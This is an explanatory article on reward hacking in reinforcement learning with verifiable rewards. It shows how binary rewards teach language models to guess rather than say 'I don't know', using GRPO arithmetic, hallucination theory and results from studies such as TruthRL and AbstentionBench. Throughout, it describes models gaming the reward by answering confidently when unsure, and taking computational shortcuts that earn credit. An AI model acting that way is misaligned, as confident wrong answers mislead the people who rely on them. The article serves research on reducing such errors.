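# Reward hacking by always answering in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

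## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and how does it score "I don't know"?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program checks each output and sets its reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a short program can check whether an answer is correct. The reward is usually binary, with one value for a correct answer and another for everything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores at least as well as an equally able model that abstains.

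RLVR comes late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that named RLVR, replaces that network with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The method became widely known through the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct final answers and tidy formatting. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics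 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### From question to reward

In a single training step, a model might get the question "A teacher buys seven boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 15 pencils. How many remain?" The training data includes the correct answer, 69, with the question.

The training program first places the question in a prompt template. The template that Guo and colleagues used for R1-Zero contains instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another, but no instructions for declining to answer. The program then generates a group of responses to the prompt from the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The responses differ because the program draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. R1-Zero's training used 16 responses per question. In a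 smaller group of eight, for example, two responses might end in 69, five in some other number and one in "I don't know".

A checker then extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the stored one, without grading the reasoning. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the *Tulu 3* checker takes the last number in the response as the answer. Other checkers look in a fixed place, such as a box around the answer. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against a set of tests.

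None of these procedures has a category for abstention. The *Quickstart* in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, describes a checker that looks for a number after four hash signs and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect or missing one. Oumi, another library, adapted its GSM8K checker from verl's, and the strict version of its search pattern accepts only digits, commas and decimal points, with an optional minus sign. If "I don't know" follows the hash signs, the extractor returns nothing. The equivalent code in XTuner gives a score of 0 to a response with no extracted answer.

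Some checkers score "I don't know" below a wrong answer. verl's *GSM8K Example* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one and 0 for no answer. A checker that extracts the last number in a response can also count an abstention as an answer. If a response to the pencil question works out that seven boxes hold 84 pencils and then gives up, the checker extracts 84 and marks it wrong.

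Developers keep the reward this simple partly to limit reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had found such models prone to it. According to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, many RLVR systems reduce the reward to 0 or 1 for a similar reason, although checkers still reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use "hack" only for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, so a wrong guess marked as wrong doesn't count.

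### From reward to update

The eight responses now have rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Training also needs a baseline, a figure for what the policy would ordinarily score on this question. *Tulu 3* uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each response's advantage is

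A = (r − m) / s

where r is the reward of that response, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. In the pencil example m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. The two correct responses get an advantage of about +1.73. The five wrong numbers get −0.58, and so does "I don't know".

With a binary reward, GRPO advantages depend only on p, the share of responses in the group that are correct. A correct response gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and every other response gets −√(p/(1−p)). When one response in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. The size of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale. *Tulu 3* uses rewards of 10 and 0, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives +1 and −1 as its example,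 but both produce the same GRPO advantages.

If every response in a group earns the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of two responses, one that abstains and one that states a falsehood. A binary reward gives both the same score, so GRPO favors neither.

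Some later algorithms treat the standard deviation differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by s, on the grounds that doing so gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Without the division, the advantages in the pencil example become +0.75 and −0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which s is zero. The choice may matter little in practice. In a small test on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% for two runs of Dr. GRPO and 52.6% for the standard algorithm, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. The choice matters even less for abstention, because these variants change how much one question counts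 relative to another, while "I don't know" and a wrong number still score the same within a group.

The update makes tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in any token's probability in one round. The original GRPO formula also divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that this reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. By the same arithmetic, an "I don't know" with no reasoning before it is penalized much more per token than a page of mistaken algebra.

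One further term in the objective pulls the other way. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Training subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from what it is trying to maximise. PPO traditionally takes the penalty out of the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

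ρ − log ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's.

Under a binary reward, only the KL term discourages training from removing the model's existing tendency to abstain, and its effect is weak. Suppose a model abstains on a question 10% of the time, and training removes those abstentions while leaving the relative odds of all its other responses unchanged. The KL divergence for the whole response is then −log 0.9, or about 0.11. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.004, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Guo and colleagues set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep measuring divergence from the original model.

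Other developers drop the term. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the term's main purpose was to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is not a concern with a rule-based checker. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, omits the term to encourage exploration.

### Correct, wrong and abstained

A standard checker marks each response as correct or incorrect, but a model can also abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining. They call this scheme deliberately simple, since it has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess". A checker also needs a way to recognise abstentions. For mathematics problems, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*,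 told the model to write "I Don't Know" in the answer box unless it was certain, which gave the checker a fixed phrase to match.

Four measures follow from the three counts. The table works them out for two imaginary models on the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Coverage (answered ÷ all questions) | 100% | 60% |
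| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Conditional accuracy (correct ÷ answered) | 50% | 75% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 50% | 15% |

Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, as the binary reward does. Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B makes fewer than a third as many errors. Accuracy equals coverage times conditional accuracy, and accuracy plus error rate equals coverage. Conditional accuracy means little without coverage, because a model could answer one easy question, decline the other 99 and score 100%. Jha and colleagues call conditional accuracy "adjusted accuracy", and Wei and colleagues call the error rate the "hallucination rate".

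Real models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Jha and colleagues gave Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before any further training, it answered 67.5% correctly. When they added "I Don't Know" to the options, the model chose it 7.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, the error rate fell from 32.5% to 27.3%, and conditional accuracy rose to about 71%.

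How well a model can choose which questions to decline depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them are. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast.

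## Why does always answering earn the highest score?

A calibrated model could use its probabilities to choose which questions to decline. But under a binary reward, declining can only lower its score, because an abstention gets the lowest possible reward.

### The argument

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns an average of

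p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero.

Rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same conclusion. Answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Abstaining earns −1, like any other response that isn't correct, so the difference is 2p. In general, if a correct answer earns a and everything else earns b, answering earns (a − b)p more than abstaining on average. A reward of −1 for wrong answers discourages guessing only if abstaining earns more than −1.

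A model can also abstain on a question with probability u and otherwise give its best answer. It then earns (1 − u)p on average, which is highest when u is zero. This holds for every question, so the highest-scoring policy answers all of them.

Always answering is the best policy whatever the model's own estimate of p, so it is the same for overconfident, underconfident and calibrated models. A guess earns 0 or 1, while an abstention always earns 0. Game theorists would call guessing a dominant choice because it does at least as well as abstaining in every case and better in some. Risk aversion doesn't change this, since the worst result of guessing equals the certain result of abstaining.

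In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test-taker who knows that the grader gives each response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0, but doesn't know which responses get 1. Their Observation 1 is that, whatever the test-taker believes about this, an abstention is never among the responses with the highest expected score. The version that *Nature* published in 2026 includes the same observation.

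In the *Nature* version's proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that the number of plausible responses is finite and that at least one of them scores 1. The probabilities of scoring 1 therefore sum to at least 1 across all the responses. With N possible answers, at least one must have a probability of 1/N or more of scoring 1. That answer has a positive expected score, so every abstention is strictly worse.

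If the checker would reject every answer, p is zero and a guess only ties with an abstention. For the argument to hold, the reward must also depend only on correctness. A penalty for each token of reasoning, for example, could make abstaining the better choice when p is very small. Access to a search engine doesn't change the conclusion, as noted in the 2025 preprint. Searching may raise p, but when it fails to settle the question, a guess still earns more than "I don't know".

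Kalai and colleagues wrote about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. The same arithmetic applies to a training reward with the same values. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes this reward as standard for short factual questions.

### The birthday example

The preprint opens with a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, its first author, and an instruction to reply only if the answer is known. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

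OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, uses a birthday to explain the incentive. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Each guess is worth only about 0.003 points on average, but wrong answers lose no points. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and would finish about 10 points ahead of a model that always abstained.

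### One model, three policies

Most question sets include some questions a model usually gets right and others it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 correctly, a 50% chance on each of another 20 and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 20. The table shows the average results of three policies.

| | Answer everything | Answer if the chance is at least 50% | Answer only if the chance is 95% |
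|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69 | 67 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 13 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Score with rewards of 1 and 0 | 69 | 67 | 57 |
| Score with rewards of +1 and −1 | 38 | 34 | 14 |
| Conditional accuracy | 69% | 84% | 95% |

The model has the same knowledge in all three columns, but it scores 12 points more by answering everything than by answering only the 60 easiest questions. The 12 extra correct answers come with 28 extra errors, which don't affect the score. On the 20 hardest questions, the model gets 2 right and 18 wrong.

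Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error harms the person who relies on the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A binary reward scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, whereas a large enough error penalty would reverse the order of the three policies.

### What makes a guess worth more

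Multiple-choice questions make guessing much more profitable than it is with birthdays. A random choice is right 50% of the time with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. Ruling out two of four options raises the chance from 25% to 50%. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability that flawed reasoning still ends at the correct option as

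(1 − w)s + w/n

where n is the number of options, w is the weight of random guessing and s is the probability of choosing the correct option for some other reason, such as the others looking implausible. With four options, w at 0.5 and s at 0.6, flawed reasoning earns the reward 42.5% of the time.

Because of such lucky rewards, the developers of two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options. Experiments by Guo, Ge and colleagues suggest that the quality of the wrong options matters more than their number. They trained models on two-option questions and varied how tempting the wrong option was. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.2% accuracy with the most tempting wrong option and 49.4% with the least tempting, while Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% and 39.9%. The models could not abstain, so these results show how well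 they learned, not how often they would decline to answer.

A lenient checker has a similar effect. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability f, answering earns p + (1 − p)f on average. With p at 0.1 and f at 0.05, a guess earns 0.145 on average instead of 0.1. Even an answer that cannot be correct then earns more on average than an abstention. Some benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long wrong responses. If a wrong answer earns 0.1, as in verl, answering earns 0.1 + 0.9p on average.

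On some problems, the model can test a guess before submitting it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) describes a problem where the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model estimated the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and multiplied runs of nearby primes until one run gave the product. The problem was meant to test number theory, but this search found the right answer and would earn full credit.

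Ren and colleagues also tried an instruction that discouraged such shortcuts and allowed the model to abstain when it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, abstentions rose from 0% to 27.3% and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, so the error rate fell from 49.4% to 35.4%. An automatic judge attributed slightly more than half of the lost correct answers to shortcuts. The instruction restricted the model's methods as well as its guesses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Still, a binary reward would lower the model's score for the 13-point loss of accuracy without crediting the 14-point fall in errors.

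### Models with different knowledge

The dominance argument compares policies for a model with fixed knowledge, so a cautious model that knows more can still outscore one that always answers. In the 100-question example, a better-informed model might have a 95% chance of answering correctly on 80 questions instead of 60. If it answered only those 80, it would get 76 right on average, compared with 69 for the original model answering all 100.

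Kalai and colleagues found both effects in an experiment with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested four models in February 2026, with and without a consistency check. For the check, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The check lowered every model's accuracy:

| | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check |
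|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% |

In every row, the more cautious version of a model is less accurate than the original. But Gemini 3 Pro with the check was still more accurate than the other three models without it.

When a model abstains, its accuracy can also understate how many questions it could answer correctly. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% on SimpleQA and the older o4-mini had 20.6%, but GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%. Kalai and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

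### The best policy and the trained policy

Training may not produce a model that always answers, even when always answering earns the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a ternary reward under which a model should answer only when its chance of being right is high enough. The paper presents this rule as idealized behavior, since a trained model may optimize the reward imperfectly or estimate its chances poorly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise cautions that a scoring rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success.

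Under a binary reward, it matters less if the model misjudges its chance p of being correct, because answering is the best policy for every value of p. Training only has to make answering more likely on every question, without teaching the model to tell which ones it can answer.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, analyze a simplified model of the learning process. Let a be the probability that the language model attempts an answer and q the probability that an attempt is correct. Under a binary reward, their equations for how the two change over time reduce to

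da/dt = a(1 − a)q

dq/dt = κaq(1 − q)

where κ sets how fast the model's skill changes relative to its willingness to attempt. If a and q both start strictly between 0 and 1, both rates of change are positive, and Chen and Li prove that a and q approach 1 from every such starting point. If q is exactly zero, neither changes, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

The equations simplify training by using a single success rate for all questions, regardless of difficulty, and by omitting the KL term. They also predict that the model will eventually get everything right, which doesn't happen in real training. But the prediction about *a* has some direct support. *KARL* (2026) reports that in an early phase of training with a binary reward, abstention fell to zero while accuracy kept rising.

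The gap between the best policy and the trained one widens when a response that the checker can't verify still earns a reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model earned a reward b for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. It earned r for claiming that the statement didn't follow, but only if a checker accepted its supporting evidence. In a control condition, this second claim earned r at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate.

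The two conditions had the same expected payoffs at the start. In one comparison, the opposite claim was worth 5% less on average than the unverified one, so the starting payoffs favored the unverified claim in both conditions. In all four runs with random payment, the model ended up making that claim almost every time, even when it was false. In all four runs with the checker, the model first shifted toward that claim too, but then recovered and correctly identified 68% to 85% of the statements that didn't follow. The model's evidence had improved during training, which raised the payoff only when a checker assessed it.

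Bottman and Oblomkov also apply their analysis to abstention. If r is the reward for a correct answer, b is the reward for "I don't know", and p is the model's current success rate, then training favors answering roughly when pr is greater than b. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so b is zero and the condition holds from the start on any question the model sometimes gets right.

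## How does training remove abstention, and how many errors remain?

Training with a binary reward can remove abstention without a specific penalty for it. Each correct response raises its group's average reward, so every abstention in that group falls below the average.

### A group of eight responses

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The same calculation as in the pencil example gives the correct answer an advantage of about +2.65 and every other response, including the abstentions, about −0.38.

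If none of the eight responses in a group is correct, they all get an advantage of zero and the group provides no signal. Training therefore doesn't encourage abstention on the questions where it would serve a user best. If at least one response is correct, any abstention in the group gets a negative advantage, so training sometimes suppresses abstention and never reinforces it.

Training suppresses abstention somewhat even on questions the model rarely answers correctly. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups will.

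This arithmetic doesn't explain why abstention disappears while errors persist. Suppose, as a simplification, that an update multiplies each response's probability by e^(0.1A), where A is its advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, one update raises the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 16.2%, and lowers wrong answers from 62.5% to 59.9% and abstentions from 25% to 23.9%. The ratio of wrong answers to abstentions stays at 5 to 2 however often the update repeats, so if training involved only this question, errors and abstentions would disappear together.

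The difference probably arises because training on one question also changes the model's responses to others. "I don't know" is much the same response to any question, so an update that makes it less likely on one question tends to make it less likely on others. A wrong answer is usually specific to its question, so making 84 a less likely answer to the pencil problem has little effect on a question about a birthday. On questions the model never gets right, abstention can therefore fall as a side effect of training on other questions, and wrong answers take its place.

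### The TruthRL experiment

Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training the same models on the same questions with GRPO, once with a binary reward and once with a ternary one. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

The main experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with accompanying web pages. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Most NaturalQuestions answers are single facts, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts. The models answered from memory in one condition and with retrieved documents in the prompt in the other, with up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG. In both conditions, the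 test prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and condition | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama, no retrieval | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
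| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, retrieval | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama, retrieval | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Binary training left almost no abstention in any condition, even though the prompt still included a request to abstain. It also produced the highest accuracy every time. The ternary runs were 5.7 to 10.3 points lower in accuracy and 29 to 58 points lower in error rate.

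Llama's abstention rate dropped to nearly zero early in training under the binary reward but stayed substantial under the ternary one. Wei and colleagues also tracked two kinds of group in the ternary run. The share of abstentions rose over training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, which provide no signal under a binary reward. It fell in groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer.

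They call the second kind "anti-abstention" groups, but the label isn't exact, because with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With these rewards, an abstention in the group of eight above would get about +0.71 instead of −0.38.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The next table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, in percent. The row for −1 is the binary run.

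| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Before training, the model abstained on 7.7% of these questions. When abstaining received a reward of −0.5, a smaller penalty than for a wrong answer, the abstention rate doubled. The model stopped abstaining only when abstentions and wrong answers received the same reward.

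On the hardest CRAG questions, where almost no training method produced correct answers, the binary-trained Llama gave wrong answers nearly 100% of the time instead of abstaining. The ternary-trained model abstained on 84.5% of these questions and was wrong on 15.5%. Groups of responses sampled for such questions would rarely contain a correct answer, so a binary reward would give little direct signal against abstaining on them. The near-total loss of abstention fits the idea that its suppression spreads from easier questions to harder ones.

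Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference answers, can also remove abstention. When Wei and colleagues tried it, none of the reference answers was "I don't know", and both models stopped abstaining entirely. Without retrieval, Qwen's error rate rose to 78.7% and its accuracy fell slightly, to 21.3%, whereas binary-reward training made the model more accurate.

The untrained model's abstentions were also somewhat useful. When Wei and colleagues sampled several responses from the untrained Llama and took the most common one, sampling more responses raised both accuracy and the abstention rate, so errors fell. After binary training, abstention stayed near zero however many responses they sampled. With large samples, the trained model could make more errors than the untrained one.

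### When errors rise and when they fall

Accuracy plus error rate equals coverage, so errors rise when training adds more coverage than accuracy. Without retrieval, Qwen's coverage rose by 15.1 points and its accuracy by only 5.9, so its error rate rose by 9.2 points. With retrieval, Llama gained 8.1 points of coverage and 14.5 points of accuracy, which cut its error rate by 6.4 points.

Binary training raised the error rate in 12 of 16 comparisons (two models on four benchmarks, with and without retrieval), including all eight without retrieval. With retrieval, the error rate fell for Llama on every benchmark except MuSiQue, and for Qwen only on HotpotQA. The retrieved documents probably explain much of the difference. They often contain the answer, so training can improve the model's ability to find it. A model answering from memory has less room to improve on facts it never learned.

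The effect on errors also depends on how often the model abstained before training. *KARL* reports a similar split on NaturalQuestions, where binary training lowered Llama's error rate from 55.3% to 43.7% but raised Qwen's from 44.5% to 63.0%. Before training, Qwen had abstained much more often than Llama.

A model's accuracy can rise even as its individual answers become less reliable. Without retrieval, Llama's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.7% after training because it answered more questions, but its conditional accuracy, the share of its answers that were correct, fell from 37.7% to 36.7%.

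When a model answers every question, its error rate is one minus its accuracy, so it can reduce errors only by getting more answers right. To halve its 63.3% error rate while still answering everything, the binary-trained Llama would have to raise its accuracy from 36.7% to about 68%. The ternary-trained version had an error rate of 20.5% with an accuracy of only 31.0%, because it could decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

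The error rate that remains after training varies widely between tasks. The Llama model trained with a binary reward got 83.6% of questions wrong on MuSiQue without retrieval, while training without an error penalty left an error rate of roughly 15% in an experiment with logic puzzles.

### Errors that more training can and cannot remove

How low the error rate can go depends on why the remaining answers are wrong. If a model solves a problem only some of the time, RLVR can reinforce the successful attempts, so these errors decline with further training.

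Other errors arise because the model represents a task badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letters in a word, which is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens instead of letters. They suggest that poor representation may also cause invented references. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause, but a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Better models and training can reduce these errors.

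Facts that follow no pattern are a different matter. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − ε − δ

where s is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once. The second term depends on m, the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364, so this term is only about half a percentage point. The third, ε, shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows. The last, δ, measures one form of miscalibration. It compares how often the training text and the model's own output contain responses that the model considers likely. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a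 large, well-calibrated pretrained model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions should concern people who don't appear in the sample. A calibrated model produces dates for such people about as often as they would appear in more training text, but it has no information about which date is right.

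The bound is also nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s. Models rarely err on national capitals. Capitals appear many times in training text, so s is near zero for them and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In controlled simulations, errors rose from about 0%, roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the error rate in some cases, as the δ term would allow.

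The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is random and independent of the others, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Most importantly, the bound constrains only calibrated models. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense, so δ is large and the bound is weak. Kalai and colleagues expect later training to reduce errors by moving a model away from the calibration it had after pretraining.

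Abstaining is the most direct way for a model to avoid errors, but a binary reward discourages it. Once the model answers every question, the calibration condition is no longer needed to show that it will make errors. If 20% of questions ask for dates that the model has never seen and cannot infer, guessing gets one in 365 of them right. These questions alone make the model wrong on about 19.9% of all questions, however well calibrated it is.

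More RLVR of the same kind wouldn't help much. The reward can reinforce a correct date only after the model happens to guess it, and for a random birthday, a group of 16 guesses contains the right date about 4% of the time. Even then, the model learns only one person's birthday.

Search can supply facts that the model never learned, if they are recorded somewhere it can reach. Some questions, such as those about birthdays that no source lists, will remain unanswerable. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to stay below 100% even with better search and larger models.

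### Abstention in reasoning models

The TruthRL experiment covers small models and factual questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar loss in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some omit essential information or rest on a false premise, while others ask about unsolved problems or matters of opinion. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining.

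Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models from which their developers had made them.

| | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions and much less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, which averages to the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects developers train reasoning models on most heavily. On problems with missing information, s1.1 often made up the missing details and solved the completed problem.

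These comparisons don't test RLVR directly, because both reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, much of it from models that had themselves gone through reinforcement learning. The Tulu 3 models allow a more direct test because checkpoints are available from after each stage of training. During RLVR, recall fell from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

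That is a much smaller decline than in the reasoning models, though in other experiments RLVR removed far more refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems. The Tulu 3 result also concerns questions that nobody could answer as written, whereas Wei and colleagues used answerable questions whose answers the model might not have learned. A model can stop abstaining when it lacks an answer and still detect questions that make no sense.

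Later work has found a similar pattern in more models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of reasoning and instruction-following models from families including Qwen3, Olmo, Falcon and Phi-4. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The instruction-following models did better at abstaining than at answering, though four of the six pairs drove this result. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering. Part of this difference may arise because the reasoning models were better at answering, since the comparison measures the gap between the two abilities. As with the AbstentionBench pairs, the models in each pair also differ in more than their use of RLVR.

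Other researchers have kept a model's weights fixed and varied how much it reasons before answering, which tests the effect of reasoning at the time of use rather than that of the training reward. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, while abstention stayed level on one set of math problems and declined on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

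Three smaller comparisons had mostly similar results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that greater reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain from robot tasks it couldn't carry out properly. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a small decline in abstention on medical questions when Qwen models used thinking mode. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), reasoning made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse at recognizing when to abstain, but made a model with 2 billion slightly better.

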